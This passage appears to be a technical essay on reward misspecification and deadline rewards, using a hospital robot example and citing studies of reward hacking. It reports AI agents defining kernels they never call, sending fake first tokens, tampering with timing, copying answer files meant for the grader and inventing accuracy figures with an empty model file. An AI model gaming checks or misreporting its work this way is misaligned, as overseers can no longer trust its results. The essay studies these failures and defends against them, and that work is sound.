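| Fault | Remaining time in the state | Reach-avoid value | Correct shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward favours earliness | No | Yes, with $\gamma = 1$ | Adds no preference for earliness but keeps an existing one |
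| Test accepts unfinished work | No | No | No |
| Agent can alter the clock | No | No | No |
| Reward ignores what follows the deadline | No | Only if the episode and the safety rule continue past it | No |

Like timed rules, all three methods depend on the designer having defined a delivery correctly. They also depend on an accurate step count. If a robot could set back its own clock, the remaining time in its state would be wrong, and it would collect the on-time reward for a delivery made at minute 40.

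### Faster traffic and longer journeys

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early experiment on a reward that favours speed. They simulated cars joining a highway from a slip road. A model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and the agent set the acceleration of the rest. The true reward favoured short journeys and gentle acceleration, while the proxy replaced journey time with average speed.

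Pan and colleagues trained the agent with neural networks of different sizes. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the cars they controlled on the slip road and never merge. The many cars on the highway then kept their speed, so the average speed rose, but the average journey time also rose because the cars on the slip road were stuck.

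An invented example shows how average speed and average journey time can both rise. Suppose ten cars must travel 3 kilometres. If all of them merge and drive at 25 metres per second, each journey takes 120 seconds. If one car stays still and the other nine drive at 30 metres per second, the average speed rises to 27 metres per second, and the nine cars each take 100 seconds. If the simulation ends after 1,000 seconds and the stuck car counts as taking that long, the average journey time rises to 190 seconds. The lift's behaviour is similar in that most trips improve slightly but a few are delayed for a long time.

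The behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in four simulated settings. The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of those the behaviour shifted suddenly. A designer who tested the speed reward on a small network would have seen cars merging normally and might have approved it for a larger one.

They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. In the highway task with the speed proxy, their detectors ranked a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one 53% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

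*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the same traffic task to illustrate a different definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, an agent is hacking if the proxy is correlated with the true reward under an existing base policy, but the agent earns less true reward than that policy does. The blocked slip road counts as reward hacking because typical human driving earns more true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

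Under this definition, whether the robot is hacking depends on what it replaces. Suppose hospital porters take the ramp on 90% of trips and the lift on 10%, and are on time on 98% of trips overall. Speed and punctuality have a correlation of about 0.78 across their trips, because the only late trips are the very long ones when the lift stalls. From these records, a manager could reasonably pick speed as a target. But a robot that maximises speed takes the lift every time and is on time on only 80% of trips, so it is hacking. If the porters had been on time on only 70% of trips, the same robot would be an improvement.

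A correlation can also disappear once the agent starts learning. *Correlated Proxies* reports that higher speeds went with shorter journeys in the traffic task, but Pan and colleagues found the opposite when they measured the correlation under their own agents' policies.

### Work that only looks finished

Some of the clearest examples of sham completion come from training language models to write *kernels*, small programs that do heavy calculations on graphics chips. The model earns reward if the kernel gives the right output and runs fast. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack that engineers saw during reinforcement learning, including one where the model defined a kernel but never used it and another where it ran a kernel but ignored the result.

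*Dr. Kernel* (2026) explains that a kernel that never runs can pass the correctness check and produce misleading timings. An earlier system, AutoTriton, gave no reward to code that lacked the marker identifying a kernel, but its model sometimes met this requirement by writing a kernel with the marker and not calling it.

Agents can also fake the event that stops the timer. In *InferenceBench* (2026), AI agents had to make a language model respond faster. In some runs, the agent's server sent a fake first token, which shortened the measured time to the first token.

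These papers describe how models cheat but give less information about how often. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek cheated. Each model got 40 separate tasks, such as searching logs or building a data pipeline, and 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks. The tasks offered shortcuts, but each task could be completed honestly. The benchmark recomputed the answers with a program the models could not access and used fixed rules to search the logs for exploits.

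The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, and its rate was 0.6%. This suggests reinforcement learning encourages exploits, though the two models also differ in other parts of their later training.

One task required the agent to prepare data, select features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. During one run, R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and found that the program never opened the model file. The agent then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file, which passed the visible checks but failed the hidden ones. In its reasoning, the model described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

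The evidence that a deadline caused this unfinished work is weak. Thaman stopped every run after 15 minutes, but the system prompt didn't mention a time limit, and the task prompts contained only the problem, the file locations and the required output. The model's mention of time may reflect an assumption that time was short, or it may be only an excuse. Thaman also didn't vary the limit, so the experiment can't show whether less time leads to more faking. The one related finding is that models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks had more on harder versions. A tight deadline also makes honest work harder, so it might have a similar effect.

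Rewarding an agent for finishing early strengthens its incentive to fake the work, just as rewarding short outputs can teach a language model to answer before it has finished reasoning.

 

Suppose honest work on a delivery takes 25 minutes and succeeds 95% of the time, while a sham takes one minute and fools the test with probability $q$. A failure of either sort earns nothing. Under the flat on-time reward, the sham pays only if $q > 0.95$, so a test that catches one sham in ten is good enough. With a charge of 0.01 per minute, the sham pays when

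$$q - 0.01 > 0.95 - 0.25, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > 0.71,$$

and the test now has to catch at least 29% of shams. A designer who removes the charge can therefore manage with a weaker test, but some test still has to look at the work itself.

Thaman found that simple changes to the environment, such as removing the agent's access to the grader's files, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%. This implies that the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

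### Changing what the clock measures

If the agent can affect the clock, the reward depends on the recorded finishing time $\hat\tau$ instead of the real one. The agent then maximises $\Pr(\hat\tau \le T)$, which it can do by finishing sooner or by changing the record. Skalse and colleagues treat such tampering as a special case of reward hacking, with the recorded reward as the proxy and the uncorrupted one as the true reward.

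Language model agents asked to speed up code have a direct reason to tamper with the timing. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent speed up code for the 235 problems in *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark of kernels drawn from 124 AI models. They flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking. That share covers every way of gaming the evaluator, so it doesn't show how often the agent tampered with the timing. They used these findings to strengthen the benchmark, which runs each submission in an isolated subprocess and scans its code for common hacks.

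A run in *InferenceBench* by GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, is a clearer case of tampering. Its server reported 118 million tokens per second, and judging by the logs, the agent had subverted the measurement. To stop agents from trading accuracy for speed, the benchmark also requires at least 95% of the baseline's 128 correct answers, or 121.6. This server got 122. One run can't show that the agent aimed for the pass mark, but it does show that a server can pass the quality check even when its speed figure is meaningless.

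*InferenceBench* scores agents by their speedup over the baseline, which has no upper limit, so a larger distortion of the measured time always earns more. A flat on-time reward would remove part of this incentive, because an agent that is already on time would gain nothing by altering the clock. But an agent that is about to be late would still gain the whole reward by doing so, so changing the shape of the reward can't solve the problem.

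The agent must not be able to tamper with the clock. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timing and accuracy checks in separate processes from the code under test. *CANN Bench* (2026) keeps the whole measurement path under the evaluator's control and rejects any run whose timing is no longer reliable. Similarly, the ward, rather than the hospital robot, should record the robot's arrival.

Knowing the fastest possible time also helps. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends comparing reported speeds with the theoretical limits of the hardware. Similarly, if the shortest route to the ward takes 10 minutes, a recorded delivery at minute 3 is false. But this check misses a robot that changes minute 33 to minute 29, which is exactly the kind of change that would earn a late robot the reward. *KernelBench v0.1* also warns that new exploits appear after engineers patch the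 known ones, and are often harder to detect.

Agents can also exploit bugs in how a simulation handles time. In a video game task by Pan and colleagues, the agent flew a plane and earned reward for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

### What happens after the deadline

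There is less evidence of this fault. The best example is still a simulated hopper that threw itself forward just before its time limit, because the fall came too late to reduce its reward.

A reward that stops at minute 30 fits a category that Pan and colleagues call misspecified *scope*, in which the proxy measures the right thing but only over a limited area or period. They tested a limit in space, using a traffic reward that measured speed only near the point where the cars merge. The true reward again fell suddenly as the networks grew. They labelled 16 policies from this test as clearly good or bad, and nine of those were bad. One would expect similar trouble from a limit in time, but their experiment doesn't test it.

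### Is the agent hacking the reward or obeying it?

A robot that takes the lift because its reward depends on mean time is doing what it was trained to do, which is to earn as much reward as possible. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) argue that calling such behaviour "reward hacking" or "specification gaming" unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

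Other researchers use "reward hacking" without implying blame. Skalse and colleagues apply it to any case in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results under the true reward. This includes the robot taking the lift, however it learned to do so. Thaman reserves the term for exploits aimed at the reward or the way it is measured, and uses "specification gaming" for the wider problem. Under this narrower definition, altering the clock counts as reward hacking but taking the lift does not.

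The narrower usage can also include work that turns out right. In one of Thaman's tasks, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. In one run, it found a file of answers left for the grader and copied them, taking two steps instead of the usual eight or so. Thaman counted the run as both correct and an exploit. Studies may differ on this, so anyone comparing their rates of reward hacking should check whether they count correct answers obtained by a shortcut or only failed tasks.

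"Obeying" describes the robot better than it describes the coding agent, because the reward is the robot's only instruction. The coding agent also has a written task, and handing in an empty model file plainly violates it, whatever the reward. But the model may not represent this as a violation. In 72% of the exploits that Thaman recorded, the model's reasoning explicitly justified the exploit, often by treating the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving.

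The designer has to change the reward to keep the robot out of the lift. Guarding the clock more closely won't help, because the robot never tampered with it.

### Checks to make before training

A few minutes of arithmetic is enough to find many of these faults. Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. Their basic method is to write down a few possible trips, decide which are better, and calculate whether the better trips earn more reward.

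Nine of the ten rewards allowed a comparison of returns between a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. One of the nine came from a racing game, where a crash matters less, but the rest were meant for driving.

The same method works for a deadline. The designer needs two on-time trips of different lengths, a late trip in which nobody gets hurt, and a crash. Here are four possible rewards for the hospital robot, without discounting:

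| Reward | On time at minute 12 | On time at minute 25 | Late, nobody hurt | Crash at minute 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 - \tau$ for delivery, otherwise 0 | 48 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if on time, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if on time, −1 for a crash, −0.1 per minute | −0.2 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| 1 if on time, −100 for a crash | 1 | 1 | 0 | −100 |

If only the deadline matters, the two on-time trips should earn the same, which rules out the first and third rewards. The late trip should also earn more than the crash. The plain on-time reward fails this second test because it gives both the same amount, and the reward with a per-minute penalty does worse because the robot earns more by crashing than by arriving late. Only the last reward passes both tests.

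To compare staying idle with taking a risk, the designer needs a probability. Knox and colleagues calculate the chance of success $p$ at which the reward is indifferent between staying put and setting out:

$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

A robot that never leaves the depot gets the same return as one that arrives late. With a crash penalty of $k$ and no charge per minute, the equation gives $p = k/(1+k)$, where $p$ is the chance of success above which the robot sets out. At $k = 100$, $p$ is about 99%, so the robot accepts nearly one crash in 100 trips. If the hospital tolerates at most one crash in 10,000 trips, $k$ must be 9,999. Under the plain on-time reward, $p$ is 0, and the robot sets out however dangerous the trip is. Under the reward with a charge of 0.1 per minute, it sets out even if it is certain to crash.

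Knox and colleagues calculated how many kilometres per crash a car would need to average for each of the nine driving rewards to favour driving over staying parked. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even under the strictest, a car would earn more reward by driving than by staying parked if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as they estimated such a driver would.

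One objection is that a large crash penalty can stop the agent from learning. An untrained robot crashes often, so with $k = 9{,}999$ it may learn to stay in the depot and never discover that it could drive safely. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest either starting from a reasonably good policy or beginning with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. In both cases, the designer works out the true penalty first.

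Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their calculations because such tasks are usually defined without it. For a deadline reward, the designer should repeat the calculation with the discount factor used in training. At $\gamma = 0.98$ per minute, the plain on-time reward is worth 0.78 for a delivery at minute 12 and 0.60 for one at minute 25, so it no longer passes the first test. The length of a time step and the rules for ending an episode can also change the result. Only one of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave the reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step in full.

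Two rewards can rank all individual trips the same way and still rank uncertain plans differently. A designer comparing trips to check a reward should therefore include at least one gamble, such as an 80% chance of arriving at minute 10 versus a certain arrival at minute 25.

Checking the reward arithmetic won't show whether the completion test is weak or whether the agent can change the clock. Engineers can look for these flaws by trying to cheat before the agent does, for example by submitting an empty file, throwing a dummy parcel through the door or setting the robot's clock back. If any of these earns the reward, the agent may learn to do it too.

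Knox and colleagues also describe a check for use once training has begun. If the agent keeps doing something odd, the designer takes one such episode, changes it just enough to remove the odd behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward is encouraging the behaviour. This check is safer than adjusting the reward until the agent looks right, because a reward tuned that way may suit only the algorithm and training time used. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards that way.

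*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of work on self-driving cars, argues that such checks are hard to do by hand in something as complex as driving. Nobody can list every trip in which a reward might encourage undesirable behavior. The survey calls for automated checking and suggests that programs that search for critical driving situations could be a first step. A robot that shares its lifts and corridors with hundreds of people is probably also too complex to check by hand, though a robot with two routes and one deadline is simple enough.
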